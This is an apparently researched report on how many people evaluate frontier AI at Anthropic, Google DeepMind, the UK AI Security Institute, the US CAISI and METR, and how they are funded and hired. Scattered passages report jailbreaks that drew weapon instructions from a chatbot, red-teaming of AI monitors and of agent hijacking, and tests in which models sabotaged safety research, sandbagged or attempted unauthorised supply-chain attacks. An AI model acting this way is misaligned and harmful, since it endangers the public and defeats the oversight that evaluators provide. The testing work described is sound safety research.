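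The team had explicit instructions to publicise its findings, and Graham knew of no other team told to do so. A team that has to publish may prefer striking demonstrations to dull negative results, and its warnings can also serve as advertising for a company that markets itself on safety. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington but also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". But the instructions are also why outsiders know so much about how the team tested Mythos Preview.

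On 11 March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The unit also included two research teams that study AI's effects on society and on the economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the unit's size at around 30 people, so the red team would have been about half of the unit. Anthropic said it was expanding all three teams.

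Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit, so the red team has the same boss as before. It no longer sits with the staff who promote Anthropic's positions to governments, who are now in a separate Public Policy organisation under Sarah Heck. This separation partly answers Weedon's concern. Anthropic's testers are also further from the model builders than OpenAI's have been since OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the independent testing group that Shevlane and colleagues recommended, although the institute's purpose is to inform the public rather than to check releases.

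A copy of Anthropic's advert for *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* saved in May, after the move, still placed the team in the Policy organisation. The advert is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted the team to do. The engineer would build autonomous AI systems to study them, create defensive agents to beat them, and connect Claude to robots. In a companion advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, Anthropic asked for tools that find and repair flaws as well as for evaluations. Both jobs were only in San Francisco, whereas the team had also been hiring in London a year earlier.

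Biology had its own sub-team in February 2025, but Anthropic's current team page, *Frontier Red Team*, lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The Mythos Preview trials show that Anthropic still tests for biological risk. Other staff may have taken over that work, or the company may regard it as part of national security. The page gives no headcount.

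### Testers with other job titles

At least four other groups at Anthropic do related work. The Safeguards team builds defences against misuse and has to check whether they work. Its members include specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). In July 2026 it advertised for its own red-teamer (Anthropic, *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, 2026). Someone searching job titles for "red team" might wrongly count this post as part of Graham's team.

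The same search would miss the alignment researchers. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists "evaluation and oversight" among that team's activities, including tests of whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of situations. Another group, Alignment Stress-Testing, looks for evidence that Anthropic's plans for keeping its models safe will fail. When its leader announced the team in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he said it would not run the evaluations that the RSP requires. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he explained how the team contributes to the framework's internal review. Its members therefore evaluate the company's safety case more than any single model, and whether to count them depends on how evaluation work is defined.

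A fourth group, Model Evaluations, builds the platform Anthropic uses to measure its models' abilities and safety. In the job posting *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, the company sought someone to lead the platform's design.

A count of the Frontier Red Team alone gives 15 and leaves out all of these people. Including everyone in the other groups would overstate the number of testers, since many of them write policy, train models or investigate abuse. Neither total includes METR's embedded evaluators, who worked inside Anthropic in autumn 2026.

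Some testing no longer needs a person for each attack. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method of breaking its chemical and biological safeguards that would match the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. A company can now do much more red-teaming without hiring, so a flat headcount is poor evidence that it is testing less.

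### Google DeepMind's less visible evaluators

Google DeepMind also has a safety framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, and staff within its wider safety group run dangerous-capability evaluations under it. Goldman reported that red teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI were closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's was, but gave no figures. There is no dated public count of Google DeepMind's evaluators to compare with Anthropic's 11 and 15.

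Google DeepMind was doing this work early. Its researchers had already built the manipulation game that Shevlane and colleagues described in May 2023, around the time Graham was starting to assemble a team. The game shows that some staff had the skills, but not whether they were full-time evaluators or researchers who later returned to other projects. Author lists would not settle this either. The list for Mythos Preview has almost twice as many names as the Frontier Red Team reportedly has members, and a similar list from Google DeepMind could be just as misleading.

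Using the size of Google DeepMind's whole safety group would create the opposite error, making its testing effort look larger than Anthropic's only because the two companies divide their teams differently. The equivalent at Anthropic would be to add the alignment and safeguards staff to Graham's 15 and count them all as evaluators.

The difference also affects how easily outsiders can notice a change. Reporters can ask Graham how many people are on his team, and they noticed when OpenAI split up Preparedness because it had a name and a head. A company that spreads evaluation through a larger group could halve the staff who do it without closing a team or removing a manager. Google DeepMind's arrangement may well produce good tests, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the company has hired more evaluators since 2023 or employs more than Anthropic does.

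## The UK AI Security Institute: building a technical team inside government

The British government has disclosed more about the size of its testing team than Google DeepMind has. In June 2023 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Three years later the AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce in that department, had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, though it still has no legal right to see the models it tests. It built this team while paying much less than AI companies, and got permission to bypass the civil service's usual hiring competitions.

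### From one researcher to more than 100 technical staff

Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023, was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, traces the idea for the taskforce to a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. Hogarth's job was to assemble researchers who could evaluate the most capable models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

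At first Hogarth tracked his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI rather than how many there were. Rajkumar had three years. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at over 50, and its second report (2023) put it at 150 on 30 October. This measure suited a team that wanted to show experts were joining, but it can't be converted into a headcount, because one veteran adds as much as several recent graduates.

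Days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. At the summit in November, nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the British government needed enough staff to take part in that testing.

In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) gave the first headcount, 23 researchers in February 2024, and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute describes all 23 as new since October. That is hard to believe, because the team's combined experience, Hogarth's own measure, rose by only 18 years between November and January, or less than one year per recruit. Either people who left took a lot of experience with them, or some of the 23 had joined earlier.

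The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the team at more than 30 people by May, but it isn't clear whether the institute met its target for the year. *Our First Year*, an anniversary review that November by the institute's director and chief technology officer (Ilott and Leung), reported that 16 models had been tested but didn't give the number of staff.

The New York Times article gave a figure of "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but a June job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, gave approximately 200 staff, including over 100 technical staff. The newspaper's figure probably covers only the technical team. If so, that team roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026. In late October, AISI still gave the number of technical staff as "over 100" and said it was "scaling rapidly". Since "over 100" is a minimum, the technical team could have grown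 a lot since June, or hardly at all.

The number of models tested did not rise as quickly. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) put the total at more than 30 in December 2025, so AISI had tested about as many models in its second year as in its first. Much of the extra work went into testing each model for more things. In 2025, AISI researchers built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

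### Hiring around the usual competition

The taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government", which described how fast the team wanted to work more than any legal freedom it had. In September 2023 it admitted that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way, and its staff had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving.

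AISI did gain one important freedom in how it chose staff. Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates government hiring and can exempt posts from competition if the needs of the service justify it. AISI approached the commission in 2024, and DSIT argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

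The two sides devised a system called "Class Approvals". The commission agrees in advance to a type of role and a set of conditions, and AISI can then make appointments that fit these terms without seeking approval for each one. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports its appointments to the commission, which checks that AISI has kept to the conditions and publishes the more senior appointments. The commission at first allowed only a few of these appointments, but raised the department's allowance once AISI had improved its reporting. It has since offered the system to other organisations.

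The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whose appointments at AISI the commission recorded between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director, who runs a large part of a department. The 15 include heads of testing and alignment and a chief information security officer, but also several research and software engineers. Because the band can refer to salary as well as grade, AISI was probably using it to pay specialists at senior managers' rates. The total number of exceptions was likely higher, because the list leaves out lower pay bands and anyone whose name the commission withheld.

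All 15 appointments were temporary and approved for 24 months. That suits people who want to spend a couple of years in public service before returning to a company or university, and some staff told the New York Times they were doing a "tour of duty". The earliest approvals will run out in 2027. AISI will then have to extend those jobs, make them permanent or find replacements, and it will need some future recruits just to keep the team the same size.

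People hired under an exception from open competition still need security vetting, which probably slows some appointments. The institute works with intelligence agencies and recruits from around the world, and checking someone who has lived in several countries takes time. Outsiders can't easily tell how many candidates it has lost to these delays.

Well-known researchers helped to attract others. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governance, joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in May 2024. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led a team on aligning highly capable AI, as he had earlier at OpenAI. When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth repeated the remark when he announced Irving's appointment, and invited readers who wanted to work with Irving to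 apply. Two Oxford professors also became research directors, and one of them, Yarin Gal, kept his university post.

AISI also drew on outside organisations. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways to govern new technology, came on secondment in 2023 to design tests of social harm. The taskforce worked with METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, on dangerous capabilities and with the security firm Trail of Bits on hacking. It had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023 and over 20 by February 2024. So when the institute had 23 researchers, a good part of its testing ability was in other organisations, and later staff counts may reflect work brought in-house as well as new work.

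### A large budget and a low pay ceiling

In October 2023, the taskforce called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge, writing, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The institute still could not match industry pay in May 2026, when the New York Times reported that staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. This was about two-thirds of the $295,000 at the bottom of OpenAI's February range for cybersecurity researchers. Many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

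The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at that rate, and described the institute as larger and better funded than its US counterpart.

If all 200 staff earned £145,000, their salaries would come to £29 million, less than half of a year's funding. Pensions, taxes and the higher pay of senior leaders would add to that, and the institute must also pay for grants and equipment. Even so, the budget could support higher salaries for its scarcest specialists. The government's limit on individual pay prevents this, so more funding alone won't close the gap with the companies.

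AISI's researchers do, however, test models from several competing companies, often before release, and can brief ministers on what they find. That may be worth a large pay cut to someone who wants to influence policy, but it's less likely to keep a person with a young family and an offer from Anthropic.

### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, according to the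 ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

Most of this was not new, as the institute had been testing models for help with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons since its first months. The larger changes were that it added ordinary crime to its subjects and dropped others, such as bias and freedom of speech, which prompted criticism from the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

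UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* reported that the institute was advertising in July 2025 for someone to lead its work on criminal misuse and for a research engineer to test how AI agents could help criminals. The work covered risk modelling, technical research and interventions. The institute had not decided what the interventions would be and was hiring people partly to work that out, but it said that a range of policy, technical and operational responses would be necessary over time.

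By early 2026, as part of the new work, AISI had set out how it would help prevent AI-generated child abuse material and had developed a way to measure how much text-based models assist with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. It had also partnered with the voice company ElevenLabs to study the security of synthetic speech.

The institute also continued to study AI's effects on society. In December 2025 its researchers published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how chatbots change people's political opinions. In October 2026 it was recruiting an engineering lead for its Human Influence team. The renaming changed which social harms the institute studied, and ministers could now justify the work as protection against manipulation and crime.

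### The red team at work

In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot refused. They then ran their own algorithm, which sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually the chatbot produced a list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions for making the mixture at home.

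The algorithm did the repetitive work, but people had to design it, choose what to ask for and recognise a dangerous answer. AISI had described one such automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February. It generates universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. In separate trials, AISI has novices or students attempt harmful tasks with a model's help to find out whether an amateur could follow the model's instructions.

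Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist from Harvard, leads the red team. He and his colleagues took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. They report such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and tells them what it has done. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies said. One reason for a company to cooperate is that it gets expert testing from people who don't work for a competitor.

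The red team does much more than persuade chatbots to break their rules. In April it reported on whether recent models would sabotage research into AI safety. In July the Control Red Team described its attacks on the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models. In September the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These tests took place in simulations, and they require staff who can build a realistic setting and work out why a model misbehaved in it.

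### What the 2026 expansion was for

By mid-2026 the institute had outgrown its management structure, and in June it advertised for two equal leaders. The director would run policy, national security and operations. The second advert, *Chief Research Officer*, described a post covering scientific direction and technical staff. According to the director's advert, the purpose of the "next phase" was to turn technical ability into "lasting international influence". That meant advising ministers, dealing with the intelligence agencies and negotiating with other governments, as well as testing models.

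The institute's leadership changed soon afterwards. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been interim director since 2025. By September Henry de Zoete was director. That month the Business and Trade Committee complained to him that the institute had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting. On 30 November the institute published a letter from two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

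Leung also left her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed this to personal circumstances. She remained as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute had already lost two senior experts, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had prominently announced in 2023 and who had returned to other work by February 2024. None of these departures appears to have been hostile, and AISI kept growing after the first two. But Leung had helped build the technical team and design its hiring system, so she will be harder to replace.

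In October, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in a package announced before the Budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government said the economy would benefit from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently caused security incidents during testing, increasing pressure on governments to act. A separate £100 million would fund a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which may compete with AISI for biologists.

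The number of people the £120 million can pay for depends on how quickly the government spends it. Spending it all in one year would almost triple the institute's budget, while spreading it over four years would increase the annual budget by less than half.

In one recent incident, the AI Security Institute's investigators found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the institute's own hacking tests. Preventing a repeat requires engineers who can contain agents and trace what they did, and in October the institute was seeking technical staff for "agentic controls and forensics". Its job board had eight entries that month, at least four of which were open invitations to express interest, not specific vacancies.

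### Access that depends on goodwill

A larger team is useful only if companies keep sharing their models. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But companies don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their best models, and no law requires companies to share anything.

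Ministers once planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an act of Parliament would define its role. Ilott and Leung described the plan in November 2024 and called it critical to giving the institute the necessary "power and independence". In March 2025 DSIT minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems. In July, when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made the same argument in October.

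These replies don't address the main difficulty. A medical regulator can check how a hospital uses an AI system, but it can't test whether an unreleased model could attack a corporate network. The government's better argument is that cooperation has worked. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief.

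By September that argument looked weaker. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that the companies restored access after 17 days. The interruption showed that the institute could lose access at a foreign government's request, even when it was on good terms with the companies.

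AISI could continue some of its work without their help. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and in July 2026 the institute compared the hacking abilities of several with those of closed models. The open models were about as good as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. A team limited to open models could warn the government about dangerous capabilities that were becoming widely available, but it would usually find them too late to help a company fix a new model before release.

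Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest it help British testing firms grow, set standards for government purchases of their services, and lead research on subjects such as verifying what AI agents have done. They also warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Their proposals would stretch those staff further unless the institute did less testing before release, the work most of its specialists joined to do.

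## The US institute: small staff, growing duties

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It has changed its name twice and had several directors. Congress has given it about $10 million a year, while its duties have grown. NIST's budget documents don't include a headcount for the institute, but the funding they list would pay for only a few dozen people.

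### Three names in three years

Vice President Kamala Harris made the announcement days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. According to a timeline from the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models.

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The press reported that month that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job. The institute was barely a year old, so it was especially exposed to these cuts.

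NIST's main research account shrank from 2,675 posts in the 2025 fiscal year to 2,450 in 2026, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. In June 2025, slides from NIST (2025) listed acting heads for one of its laboratories and for its finance, legal and standards offices. But posts in NIST's AI programme, which includes the institute, rose from 81 to 93 between the two fiscal years. The institute may still have lost people in early 2025 and replaced them later, which annual figures would not show.

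That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. CAISI stayed within NIST and became the AI industry's main government contact for testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes CAISI's new mandate as more focused on national security and foreign developments.

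The institute's third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's page of the same name, which lists the institute's duties, uses "SI" throughout. The name probably changed around the end of September 2026. NIST last modified its general AI page, now headed *Super intelligence*, on 30 September, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October.

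### A succession of directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. It then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Fall. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. In either version, CAISI lost a director who had worked at two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic researchers considering applying to CAISI would have had reason to hesitate.

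Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST less than three weeks earlier and kept that job. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

The White House was meanwhile taking closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that in April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the institute. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

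Critics of the closer relationship feared the institute might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

### Estimating the staff

An unofficial estimate put CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 in April 2026. NIST has not confirmed this rough figure, but the budget makes it plausible. NIST's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year would add 34 posts at CAISI for $16 million. At the same cost per post, CAISI's existing base of $11 million would support about 23 people. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, so $11 million would pay for 31 people if none of it went to computing power or contractors. CAISI also had a temporary federal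 loan in 2026, which could have paid for roughly ten more people.

Two other figures give only upper limits on CAISI's staff. The 93 posts in NIST's AI programme include some outside CAISI. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. That would put CAISI at fewer than 67 people if Transformer counted all of the roughly 200 people at the UK institute, or about 33 at most if it counted only the hundred or so technical staff. Without a comparable count from 2024 or 2025, none of these figures shows whether the US institute has grown.

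If CAISI has 20 to 30 staff, as estimated, the three officials moving to the White House are at least a tenth of them. Though CAISI is small, Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

### Seventeen tasks

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI 17 tasks. They cover security research, national-security evaluations, global competition in AI, measurement science, voluntary standards and coordination between agencies, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A staff of 20 to 30 would have fewer than two people per task.

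Automation helps CAISI's small staff. One of its projects concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent will read. In slides for its advisers, NIST (2026) said that CAISI had built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. An automated red-teaming system then searches for attacks using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps varying its most successful attempts, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. Ordinary security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt when an attack fails.

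CAISI also draws on other agencies' expertise through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, whose members include the energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA). The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists it could not afford to employ, but coordinating them takes up its staff's time.

CAISI took on more testing in May 2026, when it agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to match its new mandate, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new deals a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails. Later that month, the Commerce Department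 removed the section of its website about the agreements and did not explain why, according to Transformer.

CAISI also assesses Chinese models, partly to find out whether they repeat Communist Party talking points. Many of these models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without the developer's help. It published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, and in July it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK institute. The two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

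In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in CAISI, and a Republican senator, Ted Budd (2026), wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to allow publication where possible. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research", because NIST lists assessments of Chinese models released after the reported order, and draft guidance under the CAISSI name.

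All the model assessments NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models, so outsiders can't see what CAISI finds in American ones. Transformer points out that recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards credit the UK institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because it shares results with companies confidentially and the companies decide what to publish.

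CAISI's growing duties have not brought it much authority. Hacking is one of its main subjects, but in an executive order of 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models it should cover. Days before the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI appears to have tested the technology, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

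### Ten million dollars or a hundred million

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund added another $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026, bringing CAISI's funds for 2026 to about $15 million. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer includes it and puts the share at just over one-sixth.

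The administration requested no programme increases at NIST for 2026 (NIST, 2025). For 2027, it proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, to $854 million, but raising CAISI's to $27 million. AI was the only NIST programme for which it sought an increase. Part of the money was for publishing evaluations, and NIST expected to produce eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The administration made this request in April, two months before the reported order to stop publishing.

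IFP estimated that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year for all its tasks under the Action Plan. About $26 million would pay for a limited version that could run basic evaluations but would have little time for industry or international partners. The $27 million request is close to this lower estimate, and NIST prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. IFP wants a larger CAISI and based its totals on its own staffing assumptions, but it consulted leading evaluation organisations.

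Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave a similar figure at a House hearing on 22 July, saying that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". His bill, H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would establish CAISI in law but provide only $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI needed. Transformer gives another reason, that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

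The full House and Senate would still have to pass the bill, and Congress would then have to fund it in a separate spending law. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a House spending proposal that would give NIST's laboratories $725 million for 2027, slightly less than the administration requested. That could allow for a larger CAISI but does not guarantee one. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still gave the institute's allocation as $10 million a year, which suggests Congress had not yet raised it.

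### Applying for a job at CAISI

In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist to design and run evaluations. According to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, candidates had to apply through USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, where the post was officially titled "IT Specialist (AI)". CAISI also has a short form for people interested in working there, but filling it in does not count as an application. The post was open from 4 to 29 December, and NIST published its notice about it on 19 December.

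Applicants had to be US citizens, which excluded many AI researchers already working in the United States. Résumés could not exceed two pages, and reviewers would ignore anything beyond that, so a researcher who sent the usual academic CV, with pages of publications, could have the most relevant part ignored. To get credit for a job, applicants had to give its dates by month and year and the number of hours they had worked.

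The salary was $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure was the 2025 maximum for Washington on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. NIST can pay more through special categories for senior scientists and posts outside the normal competitive service, and IFP says that CAISI would need these for senior researchers and team leaders. Most of the 34 posts in NIST's 2027 request would pay less than the General Schedule maximum. The request includes $169,279 for the better-paid of two senior specialists in offensive hacking, less than half the $380,000 minimum in OpenAI's salary range for cybersecurity researchers in November 2026.

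CAISI can get help without hiring permanent staff. It accepts guest researchers, and it can borrow staff from other agencies or bring in outside experts on temporary assignments. It also works with nonprofits, including METR, SecureBio and RAND, under agreements that can give it access to private benchmarks and data. These arrangements mean CAISI doesn't have to build every test itself, but guests and borrowed staff eventually return to their employers.

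Larger workarounds would need new institutions. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships for technical staff. The foundation would need strict rules if AI companies helped pay the people who test their models. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre, sponsored by the Commerce Department, with more flexibility than existing federal institutions.

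### Why it has stayed small

Kratsios told the July hearing that recruiting for government is difficult, especially when the experts could easily earn more at a company. NIST's accounts partly support this. In the 2025 fiscal year, its AI programme had 81 posts, but its staff worked the equivalent of only 67 full-time jobs. The programme also committed only $38 million of the $51 million Congress had given it. But Trump imposed a government-wide hiring freeze in January 2025, which could have caused the same gap, and the figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not just the institute's.

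Hiring rules are a more important difference between the UK institute and CAISI than pay. The UK institute can recruit abroad and skip the usual competition. Its normal salary limit is worth about $195,000, nearly identical to CAISI's advertised maximum, and it still built a technical team of more than 100, so low pay alone is not a convincing explanation for CAISI's small staff.

Even with better rules, CAISI could not have afforded a team that size. IFP estimates a cost of $350,000 per person, so 100 technical staff would cost $35 million a year, more than twice what CAISI had in 2026. Congress kept CAISI's annual funding at $10 million from 2024 to 2026, under both Biden and Trump, so it was already small before the disputes over Burns and publishing.

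The Commerce Department also had some choice over CAISI's funding. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to spend about 70% of a research account worth roughly $1.1 billion. Moving 1% of that flexible money to CAISI would have added almost $8 million to its budget, but left less for other NIST research. The administration's 2027 request shows it was willing to pay for a larger CAISI, and its other decisions that year suggest it also wanted more control over the institute.

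Political choices about money therefore explain most of the difference in size between the US and UK institutes. Hiring rules and pay would matter more if Congress provided the $27 million, or the $100 million that Obernolte had in mind. In its request, NIST assumed that it would lose a quarter of the new staff's working time to vacancies in the first year. That assumption may have been optimistic, since any candidate would now join an institute with an acting director and uncertain freedom to publish.

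## METR: from a small project to a team that cannot hire fast enough

CAISI has been short of money. METR, one of the nonprofits it works with, could raise money in the summer of 2026 but was short of people, according to its co-founder Beth Barnes. It had 35 staff, four years after Barnes left OpenAI. METR had recently told its donors about "strong interest from candidates", but it could still be short of people because it wants to become many times larger and recruits from a small group.

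### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes was an alignment researcher at OpenAI until she left in 2022. While there, she came to think the industry needed a research organisation outside the AI companies that could judge their progress freely, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Business Insider article from that August.

Barnes's project, ARC Evals, began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who is now CAISI's head of AI safety. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, dates both the centre and its evaluations team to 2021, but she was still at OpenAI then, so the team probably formed later.

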